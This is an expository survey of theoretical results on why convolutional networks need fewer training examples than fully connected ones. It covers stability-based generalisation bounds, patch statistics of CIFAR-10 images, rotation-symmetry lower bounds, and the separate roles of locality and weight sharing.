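Each step of gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient of the training loss from the weights, where η is the step size. The largest stable η depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is λθ²/2, with a single weight θ and curvature λ, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.2 and λ = 6, this factor is −0.2, and θ quickly approaches the minimum at zero. With λ = 12, the factor is −1.4, so every step overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it began. Gradient descent is stable only if λ is below 2/η, which is 10 here.

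A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest curvature determines whether training is stable. This largest curvature is called the sharpness, and is formally the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues in 2021 showed that sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there, at the "edge of stability".

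Gradient descent can settle only at weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so Liang and colleagues study all such weights and do not need to follow the path of training.

### Which weights the limit affects

Their network has one layer of shared filters with average pooling, as in Behboodi and Cesa's bound, but each filter also has a threshold b_c:

f(x) = Σ_c u_c · (1/P) Σⱼ s(⟨w_c, φⱼ(x)⟩ − b_c) + β

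A filter responds to a patch if the inner product exceeds the threshold. The network predicts a number, and the loss is half the average squared error. If the sharpness is at most 2/η, the weights satisfy

Σ_c |u_c| · ‖w_c‖ · g_c ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1) · (root-mean-square training error).

The product |u_c|·‖w_c‖ is the size of filter c, and g_c depends on its responses to the N·P training patches:

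g_c = e_c · √( p_c² + ‖m_c‖² )

Here p_c is the share of patches to which the filter responds. With the filter rescaled to norm 1, e_c is the average amount by which its response exceeds the threshold, counting zero for patches below it. The vector m_c is the average of all patches, with those that trigger no response replaced by zero vectors.

The proof bounds the sharpness from below. For the squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives has two parts. One of them is proportional to the training errors and can lower the sharpness by at most 2(R + 1) times the root-mean-square error. The other has a largest eigenvalue at least as big as the squared length of the average gradient of f over the training images. Working out that gradient gives

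1 + Σ_c [ u_c² (p_c² + ‖m_c‖²) + ‖w_c‖² e_c² ],

and since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, this is at least 1 + 2 Σ_c |u_c|·‖w_c‖·g_c. Setting the sharpness to at most 2/η and rearranging gives the theorem.

With η = 0.2 and no training error, the right-hand side of the theorem is 4.5. Suppose all patches have norm at most 1, and a filter responds to half of them, exceeding its threshold by an average of 0.5 on those patches. Then g_c is at least 0.125, and the filter's size can be at most 36. If the filter responds to only one patch in a thousand, by the same margin, g_c is below 0.00000071 and the limit on its size is above six million. Stability therefore restricts filters that respond to many patches but barely restricts those that respond to very few. Whether a network can overfit depends on whether such selective filters exist for the training patches.

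### Two ways to cut up the same input

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a point (z₁, z₂, z₃) drawn at random from the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Adding two zeros after each coordinate gives the nine-entry input (z₁, 0, 0, z₂, 0, 0, z₃, 0, 0). There are two natural ways to divide this input into three patches.

| Patches made of | First patch | Second patch | Third patch |
|---|---|---|---|
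| neighbouring entries | (z₁, 0, 0) | (z₂, 0, 0) | (z₃, 0, 0) |
| every third entry | (z₁, z₂, z₃) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A gradient step changes a filter by a weighted sum of the patches that activate it. If each patch consists of neighbouring entries, all patches lie on one line, so training can change only the first of the filter's three weights. Training can change all three if each patch consists of every third entry instead.

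The two divisions also differ in how easily a filter can single out one patch. Grouping neighbouring entries turns 1,000 inputs into 3,000 patches on a line between −1 and 1. A filter responds to everything on one side of some point on that line, so it can single out only the patch at either end. A filter with norm 1 and a threshold of 0.9 responds to about 5% of the patches, or 150 of them. Grouping every third entry puts the 1,000 nonzero patches on a sphere. A plane can cut off a small cap around any one of them, so a filter can single out each of these patches.

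Both divisions have three non-overlapping patches of three entries, so the factor √(O/P) is the same for both, and so is the earlier bound for average pooling. The stability limit differs between them.

### Inputs spread evenly over a sphere

The main positive result of Liang and colleagues concerns inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Suppose that the sharpness is at most 2/η, that the labels and the network's outputs are bounded, and that k is less than d(d − 3)/(d + 3). Then with high probability the generalisation gap, measured in squared error, is at most a constant times N^(−a), up to logarithms, where

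a = (d − k)(d + 3) / (6d² − 2kd + 6d − 6k).

The constant depends on d, and it also grows with P, 1/η and the limit on the outputs. For d = 1,024 and k = 9, the exponent is

a = (1,015 × 1,027) / 6,279,114 ≈ 0.166.

Halving the bound therefore takes about 65 times as many examples (2^(1/0.166)), compared with four times as many for a bound that falls as 1/√N.

| Filter | Exponent a | Data needed to halve the bound |
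|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.166 | 65 times |
| 5 by 5 | 0.164 | 68 times |
| 11 by 11 | 0.153 | 92 times |
| 16 by 16 | 0.137 | 160 times |

The result relies on the patches having small norms. An input has norm 1, but a patch with 9 of its 1,024 entries has a root-mean-square norm of only 0.094, so most patches lie close to the origin. The proof fixes a norm r and sets aside the few inputs that have a patch with norm above r. On the remaining inputs, a filter of norm 1 never responds if its threshold is above r, and always responds, acting as a linear function, if its threshold is below −r. The other filters respond to some minimum share of patches, so stability limits their size, and a covering argument then bounds the generalisation gap.

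In a fully connected network, the only "patch" is the whole input, whose norm is always 1. The inputs therefore have no dense middle, and a filter can separate any one of them from all the others. Liang and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that stability gives no useful guarantee for fully connected networks on such inputs. Something other than stability could still prevent these networks from overfitting.

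Liang and colleagues' bound for local networks is non-vacuous, as they say, in the sense that it tends to zero as N grows. But at realistic values of N, the constants matter much more than the exponent. For d = 1,024 and 3 by 3 patches, r must be around 0.2 in the proof for more than 99% of inputs to have no patch longer than r. A filter of norm 1 with a threshold just below 0.2 responds to fewer than one patch in ten billion, while 50,000 images contain only 51 million patches. Stability hardly restricts such a filter, so the argument gives no guarantee at 50,000 images.

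In simulations, the gap fell faster than the theorem requires. Liang and colleagues used non-overlapping patches of 10 entries and between 128 and 1,024 training examples, with noisy labels produced by a small network of the same local type. The gap fell roughly as N^(−0.34) for d = 100 and N^(−0.86) for d = 400. For a fully connected network it hardly fell (N^(−0.03)), but they tested that network only at d = 10, so the comparison does not hold the dimension fixed. The faster fall at larger d may also have a simpler cause. The typical norm of a patch drops from 0.32 at d = 100 to 0.16 at d = 400, so the same weights produce smaller outputs and can fit less noise.

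### One recognisable patch per image is enough to memorise

Local filters don't prevent overfitting if the patches are easy to tell apart. Suppose that no training patch has norm above 1, and that every image with a nonzero label contains a patch of norm exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else in the training set. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most N filters can then fit all the labels exactly, whatever they are, with a sharpness of at most

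1 + (D² + 2/P²)/N,

where D is the largest absolute value of a label. For N = 512 and labels between −1 and 1, this is less than 1.01, far below the stability limit of 10 for η = 0.2.

The construction gives each image its own filter, a copy of that image's unique patch. The filter's inner product is 1 with this patch and less than 1 with every other training patch. A threshold between 1 and the next-highest value makes the filter respond only to its own patch, and the output weight scales this response to equal the label. Sharpness stays low because changing one of these filters affects the prediction for only one of the N images.

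If the patch is the whole input, the same theorem covers fully connected networks. Any set of distinct inputs of norm 1 meets the theorem's condition, so stability cannot rule out memorisation on a sphere.

Liang and colleagues also trained a local network on inputs of this kind, each made up of eight patches drawn independently from a sphere in ten dimensions. With 512 examples, the network fitted the noise in the labels while its sharpness stayed around 10. Many of its largest filters responded to only a small share of the patches, as the theory predicts.

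### How the patches of real images are distributed

To see which case natural images resemble, Liang and colleagues sampled ten million 3 by 3 patches from the CIFAR-10 training images. With three colour values per pixel, each patch has 27 entries. Three of the 27 directions contained 90% of the variance. In whole images, which have 3,072 entries, the same share was spread over more than 100 directions. Small patches can be expected to have low variance because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

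A second measurement, half-space depth, captures isolation more directly. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through the point can leave on one side. It is about 0.5 in the middle of a symmetric cloud and near zero for a point that a cut can separate from almost all the others. Liang and colleagues plotted the share of points whose depth exceeds each value from 0 to 0.5, and the area under the curve was much larger for patches than for whole images. (For this measurement, their appendix describes 4 by 4 patches with a stride of 2, but the main text describes 3 by 3 patches.) They tried only 512 random directions for the cuts, which makes every depth look larger than it is. This error is probably larger for whole images, which have more directions to search, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

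These measurements describe typical patches, but memorisation needs only one unusual patch per image. A 32 by 32 image has 900 patches of 3 by 3 pixels if the filter stays inside the border. Even if 899 of them lay deep inside the cloud, a filter could still store the image's label through the last one. The variance figure doesn't rule this out either, since a patch can stand out in one of the 24 directions that together contain only 10% of the variance. A stronger test would measure the depth of the most isolated patch in each image.

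The experiment on CIFAR-10 images also favours the local network by design. Liang and colleagues replaced the real class labels with the outputs of a fixed network of 20 filters, which read the same 3 by 3 patches as the local network, and added noise with a variance of 1. They trained a local and a fully connected network, each with 1,024 hidden units, on 1,024 images. Both reached a sharpness of about 10. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the local network's training loss levelled off near the noise level and its predictions on new images were much more accurate. This shows that a local network can resist noise on real images when a local rule produced the labels, but the experiment did not test whether the same happens with real class labels such as "cat" and "ship".

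As in Galanti and colleagues' bound, the k entries of a patch need not be neighbours, because on a sphere nine scattered entries have the same distribution as nine adjacent ones. The theory does not need weight sharing either, since Liang and colleagues prove a version with the same exponent that uses separate filters at each position and no average pooling. Spatial locality matters only because neighbouring pixels in images resemble one another.

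No theorem yet connects the measured patches to the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, because the proofs assume inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. The proofs also assume gradient descent on the full training set with a squared loss, whereas most image networks train on small batches with cross-entropy. Extending them to deep networks is harder still, partly because the second layer's inputs are patches of features that change during training. A single filter responds to everything on one side of a flat cut, but a later layer can combine several cuts to enclose a small region in the middle of the cloud, isolating a patch that no single filter can. Half-space depth then no longer measures how hard a patch is to isolate.

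### Classifiers built from a dictionary of patches

The idea that small patches are easy to learn from predates this theory. The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) discusses experiments in which simple clustering of patches worked almost as well as more sophisticated ways of learning features. It conjectures that clustering worked this well only because patches have far fewer dimensions than whole images, so a large data set can cover most of the edges that occur in 6 by 6 patches.

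Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, tested how far a classifier can get with patches alone. Their method has no trained filters:

1. Draw a few thousand 6 by 6 patches at random from the training images to form a dictionary.
2. Whiten all patches, which means rescaling them so that every direction has about the same variance.
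3. For every patch of an image, record which 40% of the dictionary patches are nearest to it, as a list of ones and zeros.
4. Average these lists over small regions of the image and train a linear classifier on the result.

The method reached 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 dictionary patches and 86.7% with 60,000. Replacing the dictionary with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 78.6%. The choice of patches mattered much less. With a dictionary of 2,048 patches, training the dictionary along with the classifier made almost no difference, and taking the patches from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The patches therefore seem to capture something common to natural images rather than details of one training set. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the method chose the right class out of 1,000 for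 33.2% of images.

Thiry and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the set of patches from the distances between neighbours. When a set has few dimensions, the distance from a patch to its k-th nearest neighbour grows quickly with k, whereas in many dimensions the neighbours are all about equally far away. Even after whitening, the estimated dimension was only about 10% of the number of entries in a patch, or roughly 11 for a 6 by 6 colour patch with 108 entries.

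This supports the claim that patches have few dimensions, but Thiry and colleagues found that whitening, which magnifies the directions with little variance, greatly affected accuracy. Those directions therefore contain information that a good classifier uses. A network that learns to use them works with a more varied set of patches than the figure of three directions out of 27 suggests.

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2022) proved a learning guarantee for a similar method in *Efficient Learning of CNNs using Patch Based Features*. Their algorithm clusters unlabelled patches into a dictionary, describes each image by the dictionary entries near its patches, and trains a linear classifier. The guarantee assumes that some convolutional network with one hidden layer labels every image correctly, and that the patches have a small covering number, meaning that a modest number of small balls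 can contain them. The number of examples needed for a given error grows at most polynomially with that covering number.

A cover of the patches, like the grid of weights in the earlier example, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a polynomial guarantee is useful only if the patches have few dimensions or form tight clusters. Brutzkus and colleagues observed such clustering in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their algorithm outperformed an ordinary convolutional network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10. They also showed that the guarantee fails without their assumptions about the patches. Their result is stronger than a bound on the gap because it guarantees low error on new images, but it applies to their algorithm, which learns its filters by clustering, and not to a network trained by gradient descent.

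An earlier paper, *On the Inductive Bias of a CNN for Orthogonal Patterns Distributions* (2020), analyses stochastic gradient descent on artificial images made of mutually perpendicular patterns. The number of examples it needs depends on the number of entries in a filter, not on the number of hidden units. The VC dimension of the same networks is exponential in the filter size, so some other training algorithm could need exponentially many examples. As in the theory of Liang and colleagues, the training algorithm restricts the network in a way that the architecture does not.

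### Predicting the error from the size of the patches

*CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk, 2022) proposes a formula for the test error that doesn't use the trained weights. It starts from the distance between a new input and the nearest training example. If inputs evenly fill a space with d dimensions, this distance shrinks as N^(−1/d) with N training examples, so for colour images with 3,072 entries, halving it takes 2^3,072 times as many images. A 4 by 4 colour patch has only 48 entries, and each image supplies hundreds of patches. Because a pixel's colours are strongly correlated, Madala and colleagues count only 16 of the 48 entries, so halving the distance takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many patches.

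Small patches have a disadvantage, because a few pixels of fur or sky may not identify the object. The formula therefore adds a term for mislabelled patches, which grows as the patch shrinks. If a patch covers a share a of the image, the predicted error is

(1/√P) · [ (NP)^(−3/k) · a^(−1/k) + ½ · √(number of classes) · ln(1/a) ].

The factor 1/√P comes from averaging the predictions for all patches and assuming their errors are independent. P is the effective number of patches, which is smaller than the actual number because neighbouring patches overlap.

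Madala and colleagues report that the formula follows the measured errors reasonably well, but they chose its functions and constants by hand and call these choices preliminary. Changing only the effective number of patches changes the prediction a great deal. For 8 by 8 patches on CIFAR-10, the formula predicts an error of 21% when all 625 patches are counted and 74% when only every fourth position in each direction is counted. The measured error was 15.8%. With their settings, the number of training images also has no visible effect on the prediction, so the formula can't explain why convolutional networks need fewer of them.

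Their experiments are more informative than the formula. They trained a ResNet18 on random patches, giving each patch the label of the image it came from. To classify an image, they averaged the network's outputs over all its patches. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Patch | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Gap | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test | Gap |
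|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 (whole image) | 100 | 93.5 | 6.5 | 99.9 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| 24 by 24 | 100 | 94.6 | 5.4 | 99.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| 16 by 16 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 99.9 | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| 8 by 8 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 14.4 | 99.6 | 56.7 | 42.9 |
| 4 by 4 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 69.4 | 40.2 | 29.2 |

The network reached 84.2% accuracy with 8 by 8 patches, so small patches contain much of the information needed to predict the label. Patches slightly smaller than the image even improved test accuracy, probably because random cropping gives the network more varied training data.

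However, smaller patches did not reliably reduce the gap. On both data sets, the gap was much larger with 8 by 8 patches than with whole images, and the network still fitted about 99% of the training images. The limits on a single filter do not apply to ResNet18 because it processes each patch with many layers.

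## Is it proved that networks without local filters need more examples?

Yes, this has been proved for certain artificial tasks and training algorithms. On one such task, a fully connected network (FCN) trained by gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the input dimension d, while the number a convolutional network (CNN) needs does not depend on d. The proofs concern inputs made of random noise or simple patterns, so they don't prove the same for photographs.

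A wide fully connected network (FCN) can imitate any CNN, so the proofs have to restrict the training algorithm. They do this using a symmetry of gradient descent.

### Gradient descent on rotated inputs

An image with 1,024 pixels is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A rotation of this space keeps all lengths and angles but mixes the pixels with one another, so a rotated photograph generally looks like noise. (Reflections count as rotations here.)

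Let W be the first-layer weights of a fully connected network and U a rotation matrix. The network uses an image x only through the product Wx. A second network trains on the rotated images Ux. Its first layer starts at WUᵀ, and its other weights start at the same values as the first network's.

1. Both networks start with the same outputs, because WUᵀ · Ux = Wx.
2. The first-layer gradient is a sum of error terms multiplied by the inputs. The second network's inputs contain an extra U, so its gradient is the first network's gradient times Uᵀ.
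3. After one step, the second network's first layer therefore still equals the first network's times Uᵀ. The same holds after every later step.
4. At the end of training, the second network gives Ux the label that the first network gives x.

If the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, W and WUᵀ are equally likely starting points. The FCN then has the same expected accuracy on a task as on every rotated version of it, so it can learn the task only if it can learn all the rotated versions.

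Li and colleagues illustrate the need for more examples with images in which one pixel is +1 or −1 and all others are zero. The label is the sign of that pixel. With fewer than d/2 training examples, there is at least a 1/2 probability that the nonzero pixel of a new image was zero in every training image. In that case, reversing the pixel's sign is a reflection that leaves the training images unchanged but reverses the new image's label. The FCN is therefore equally likely to predict "plus" for the new image and for its negative, so it gets half of such images wrong and its total error is at least 25%. A CNN with a linear 1 by 1 filter and a sum over positions can learn the task from one example, because the weight it learns at one pixel applies to all the others.

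### Comparing the energy in two halves

In Li and colleagues' main task, each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The label indicates which half of the input, first or second, has the larger sum of squares ("energy"). They prove that every training algorithm with the rotation symmetry needs at least on the order of d² examples to get below some fixed error rate.

The proof is based on how many different tasks the FCN must be able to learn. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), one rotation turns the difference in energy into the inner product of the two halves. Rotating one half then gives a new task for every rotation matrix with d/2 rows. Such a matrix has (d/2)(d/2 − 1)/2 free parameters, or 130,816 for d = 1,024. The number of clearly different tasks grows exponentially with the number of free parameters.

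Rotating Gaussian inputs does not change their distribution, so only the labels give information about which task is the right one. N labels can form at most 2^N patterns, so N must be at least about the logarithm of the number of tasks. That logarithm is 130,816 times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The Gaussian inputs also make the result stronger than those from an earlier type of argument, which Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. That argument shows that each training algorithm has a hard task, but the same task might be easy for another algorithm, even one that differs only in its learning rate. With Gaussian inputs, one task is hard for all algorithms with the symmetry.

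The CNN in the proof has a single 1 by 1 filter. It squares each response, adds up the squares in each half, and combines the two sums with two output weights and a threshold. This class has VC dimension 3, so the number of examples it needs depends on the target error and the confidence level but not on d. Gradient descent on the output weights is enough to fit the training labels.

The CNN in the proof fits the task unusually well, and its success does not depend on translation invariance. Shifting the input by half its length, with wrap-around, swaps the two halves and reverses the label. A CNN that pools over all positions gives both versions the same label, so its error is exactly 50% however many examples it is trained on. The CNN in the proof avoids this only because it pools each half separately.

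The bound is more explicit for a related regression task, where the target is a weighted sum of the squares of the d input entries and the weights are unknown. To reduce the mean squared error to a fraction ε of the average squared target, the FCN needs about (1 − ε)d²/2 examples in the worst case, while a CNN with a 1 by 1 filter and one output weight per position needs at most d. For d = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, the FCN needs about 470,000 examples and the CNN at most 1,024.

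Li and colleagues' experiments used a different version of the energy task. The inputs were colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the label indicated whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. A CNN can pool over all positions in this version because its filters have separate weights for each colour. CNNs with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently outperformed FCNs with thousands of hidden units, both on Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10 images. The theorem does not cover CIFAR-10 images, so the result on them is evidence that the gap does not depend on Gaussian inputs, although the label was still artificial.

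### Training methods outside the argument

The rotation symmetry holds for gradient descent with full or small batches, including with momentum, any learning rate schedule, and a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights. Only the first layer has to be fully connected and start from Gaussian weights, so the lower bound applies even if convolutional layers follow.

The popular training methods Adam and AdaGrad lack this symmetry because they adjust the step size for each weight separately, and a rotation mixes the weights. Penalising the absolute values of the weights also breaks the symmetry, as does drawing the first-layer weights uniformly from an interval. So does training on shifted copies of the images, since shifting a rotated image generally differs from rotating a shifted one. Many practical training runs use at least one of these methods.

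For Adam and AdaGrad, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result based on reordering the pixels. Each input is a row of d pixels, two of them white and the rest black. In one class the white pixels are neighbours, and in the other one black pixel separates them. Suppose a new image has white pixels at positions 5 and 6, and positions 6 and 7 are black in every training image. Swapping positions 6 and 7 leaves the training set unchanged but moves the new image into the other class. The FCN therefore can't tell the two classes apart on such images.

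Any algorithm with this symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to 25%. With probability 1 − δ, a CNN makes no errors after log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples. For d = 1,024 and δ = 0.01, the FCN needs at least 103 examples and the CNN needs 9.

### The earlier result for linear filters

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?* (2018), studied a linear network with a single filter, whose responses are summed over all positions. The training targets come from an unknown filter of the same type, plus noise. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of k/ε² examples with the filter, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of d/ε² with an unrestricted linear predictor, where k is the number of entries per patch and d is the number in the whole input. For an input made of 64 non-overlapping patches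 with 16 entries each, k is 16 and d is 1,024.

If the output weights are also unknown, the number for the CNN becomes (P + k)/ε², or 80/ε² in this example. That result requires patches with little overlap. For filters that move one entry at a time, the upper bound is larger than d/ε², so it shows no advantage over the linear predictor. Du and colleagues suspect that their proof is inefficient in this case.

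Their upper bounds also grow more slowly than norm-based ones as the target error ε shrinks. When a norm-based bound on the mean squared error falls as 1/√N, reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, compared with 1/ε² under their bounds. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 100 times 1/ε². The improvement relies on the assumption that a convolutional filter produced the targets.

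For Gaussian inputs, the rotation argument removes Li and colleagues' objection that the bounds for the filter and the linear predictor concern different tasks. Applying the filter at each position and summing the results gives a linear function, and rotating that function can produce any linear function of the same norm. A linear predictor trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights must therefore be able to learn all of these functions, even if the actual target is convolutional.

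### Separate symmetries for locality and weight sharing

Comparing CNNs with FCNs can't show whether locality or weight sharing causes the difference. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) added locally connected networks (LCNs) to the comparison.

The inputs are again d Gaussian numbers, divided into neighbouring pairs. Within each pair, the target function subtracts the square of the second number from the square of the first. It adds up these differences over each half of the input, then multiplies the two sums. The function also has a scaling factor and an upper limit on its size. The networks have log₂d layers, and each filter reads two values at a time.

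An LCN has two separate first-layer weights for each pair, drawn from the same distribution at initialisation. Swapping the two entries of one pair in every input therefore doesn't affect how well the LCN learns, but it reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the target. The LCN must therefore be able to learn all 2^(d/2) combinations of signs, which takes on the order of d examples when the labels contain noise. In a CNN, all pairs share the same two weights, so swapping the entries of a single pair is not a symmetry.

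| Network | Symmetry of training | Examples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | all rotations of the input | at least d² |
| LCN | exchanging the entries within any pair | at least d, at most about d log⁴ d |
| CNN | none of the exchanges within single pairs | at most about log² d |

The bound for CNNs is low because weight sharing leaves only on the order of log d weights in the whole network. The lower bound for LCNs also holds for Adam, while the one for FCNs requires the rotation symmetry. Both lower bounds are proportional to the variance of the label noise, so they are uninformative when the labels have no noise.

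The logarithms matter at ordinary image sizes. For d = 1,024, log⁴ d is larger than d, so with constants of 1 the upper bound for LCNs is above the lower bound for FCNs. The comparison therefore shows an advantage of locality only for much larger inputs.

Lahoti and colleagues also point out that Wang and Wu's upper bounds apply to the network that minimises a penalised training loss, which gradient descent may not find. The lower bounds apply to networks trained by gradient methods, so part of the difference between the bounds could come from the training algorithm rather than the architecture.

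### A signal hidden in one of many patches

Lahoti and colleagues also object that the tasks in both earlier papers are unlike images. The difficulty in those tasks comes from how two halves of the input interact, whereas a cat in a photograph is a local pattern that can appear anywhere. In their own task, each image has P separate patches with k entries each. One randomly chosen patch contains an unknown pattern of norm 1, with a plus or minus sign that determines the label. Every entry also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ².

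The patches don't overlap, so the pattern points in a different direction of the input space at each position, and the P directions are perpendicular. Learning some of them barely helps an FCN learn the others, so it has to learn each one from the roughly N/P examples in which the pattern appears at that position. Estimating one direction in a space with Pk dimensions takes on the order of σ²Pk examples, so all P directions take on the order of σ²P²k. An LCN also learns P separate patterns, but each has only k entries, so its lower bound is σ²Pk. A CNN can use all the examples to learn one pattern.

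The table applies these rates to 64 patches of 16 entries, with constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors dropped. The last column uses σ² = 1/P, roughly the highest noise level the theorems allow.

| Network | Examples needed | 64 patches of 16 entries | With σ² = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | at least σ²P²k | 65,536σ² | 1,024 |
| LCN | at least σ²Pk | 1,024σ² | 16 |
| LCN | at most σ²P(P + k) | 5,120σ² | 80 |
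| CNN | at most σ²(P + k) | 80σ² | 1.25 |

The upper bounds come from training with two gradient steps. After the first step, the filter points weakly towards the pattern. A threshold then removes the responses to patches that contain only noise, so the second step can recover the pattern accurately. This works only if the noise is weak. At σ² = 1/64, the noise in one patch has a norm of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the pattern. The term P in the bound for CNNs comes from the analysis of gradient descent and may not be necessary.

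The figures in the last column illustrate the scaling but are not guarantees. The proof for CNNs assumes that σ is at most 1/(100√(P ln³(Pk))), which is about 0.00007 here. At that noise level, the formula for the FCN gives 0.0003 examples. The theorems also include minimum sample sizes, such as 40P = 2,560 for the FCN. The lower-bound proof only assumes this minimum, so it does not show that the FCN needs 2,560 examples.

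The argument from the one-pixel task gives a lower bound that holds at any noise level. Suppose the pattern never appeared in patch 7 during training. Reversing its sign in that patch is a reflection that leaves the distribution of the training set unchanged, so training gives an FCN or LCN no information about which label goes with which sign there. Its expected squared error on images with the pattern in patch 7 is therefore at least 1. The probability that a given patch has never contained the pattern after N examples is (63/64)^N. To reach the error of 0.0025 that Lahoti and colleagues use in their lower bounds, both networks therefore need at least 381 examples. The argument doesn't apply to a CNN, because a CNN uses the same filter in every patch.

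### Max pooling

Brutzkus and Globerson, in *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (2021), consider a similar task without noise. Every patch contains one of several mutually perpendicular patterns. One pattern appears only in positive images, another only in negative images, and the rest appear in both. The CNN has many filters, followed by a rectifier, max pooling and output weights.

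As in the 2020 analysis of perpendicular patterns, the VC dimension is exponential in the filter size, but gradient descent needs far fewer examples than the VC dimension implies. With P patches of k = 2P entries, the VC dimension is at least 2^(k/2 − 1), which is more than two billion for k = 64. If gradient descent trains one layer after the other on N examples and there are more than 8k³ filters, the test error is on the order of √(k/N), so the number of examples needed for a given error is proportional to k.

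The proof follows two groups of filters. At the start of training, one group happens to respond most strongly to the positive pattern and have a positive output weight, and the other happens to respond most strongly to the negative pattern and have a negative output weight. Training strengthens these responses, while the remaining filters stay small. The output layer can then separate the data it receives with a large margin and small weights, and a norm-based bound gives the result.

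The comparison with FCNs is much weaker. Brutzkus and Globerson show that a known upper bound for FCNs is larger on this task, but that bound might be loose. Their experiments, in which CNNs clearly outperformed FCNs, are better evidence of a difference.

### Signals that are global or tied to a position

The proofs use tasks that suit local, shared filters, and the bounds change with the task. If the pattern in Lahoti and colleagues' task always appears in the same patch, the lower bound for the FCN falls from σ²P²k to σ²Pk, and the LCN's falls from σ²Pk to σ²k. Locality still reduces the lower bound by a factor of P, but the factor of P that separated LCNs from CNNs disappears, because an LCN can now learn its one useful filter from all the examples.

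If the pattern covers the whole image, there is one patch with k = d. All the rates in the table are then on the order of σ²d, and the three architectures are essentially the same network. Smaller patches would not help, because no single filter could cover the whole pattern.

Wang and Wu show that deep CNNs can learn targets that depend on only a few entries, however far apart. With filters of two entries and a stride of 2, each layer can keep either the first or the second value of every pair. To select entry 4 out of 8, the first layer keeps entries 2, 4, 6 and 8, the next keeps 4 and 8, and the last keeps 4. Selecting one entry therefore takes only log₂d shared filters, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as log² d. This result again applies to the network that minimises a penalised loss.

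An experiment tested this with 4,096 input entries and 400 noise-free examples. A six-layer CNN learned both the sum of the first two entries and the sum of the first and last entries. A two-layer FCN and ordinary linear regression fitted the training data but failed on new inputs. So a network with local filters can learn a target that depends on distant entries or fixed positions, as long as pooling doesn't remove the position information.

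This requires depth. Wang and Wu prove that with two-entry filters, a CNN with 1,024 inputs and nine layers cannot accurately represent the product of entries 1 and 513, whatever its weights, but ten layers are enough. Without downsampling, the product of the first and last entries requires at least 1,023 layers.

No architecture can learn all the rotated tasks from few examples. The counting argument for the energy task applies to every algorithm that learns all the rotated versions, including a CNN. So a CNN that learns the original task from a constant number of examples must need on the order of d² examples for some of the rotated ones. Its advantage depends on the task having the structure built into its filters.

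### From Gaussian noise to photographs

The rotation symmetry is a property of training, so it holds for photographs too. Multiplying every CIFAR-10 image by the same random rotation matrix makes the images unrecognisable to a person. It does not change the expected test accuracy of an FCN trained by plain gradient descent from Gaussian weights, so this training makes no use of which pixels are neighbours.

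Besides this symmetry, the lower bounds also require inputs that give little or no information about which rotated task is the right one. Gaussian noise meets this condition exactly, but photographs do not. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this correlation remains in the rotated data as directions with high variance. An FCN can therefore learn something about the structure of the images from the inputs alone.

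The effective dimension may also be much smaller than the number of pixels. If all images lay in a subspace with 100 dimensions, gradient descent would never change the first-layer weights in the other directions, and those weights would not affect the predictions. For the energy task within that subspace, the lower bound would be on the order of 100² rather than 3,072², about 940 times smaller. Real photographs are not confined to such a subspace, and directions with little variance can still matter for the label. The number of examples an FCN needs on photographs therefore depends on how the labels relate to these low-variance directions, and the Gaussian tasks leave out that relation.

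## Which saves more examples, locality or weight sharing?

Whether locality or weight sharing saves more examples depends on how complicated a rule the network has to learn within each patch. If the rule can be any smooth function of the pixels, locality usually saves far more, because it makes the error fall faster as the training set grows. If the rule is simple, such as one linear filter followed by a fixed non-linear function, weight sharing can save more. It typically reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about P, the number of positions that share the filter, but only if the target treats all positions alike.

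### Exponents and constant factors

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples N. It often follows a power law, error ≈ C × N^(−β), where β is the learning-curve exponent. An architecture can save examples by lowering C or by raising β. Lowering C cuts the number of examples needed by the same factor at every target error, while the saving from a higher β grows as the target error shrinks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples, or 1,024 times if β = 1/10.

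Both quantities can be calculated for kernel regression, which predicts a number for a new image from its similarity to the training images:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

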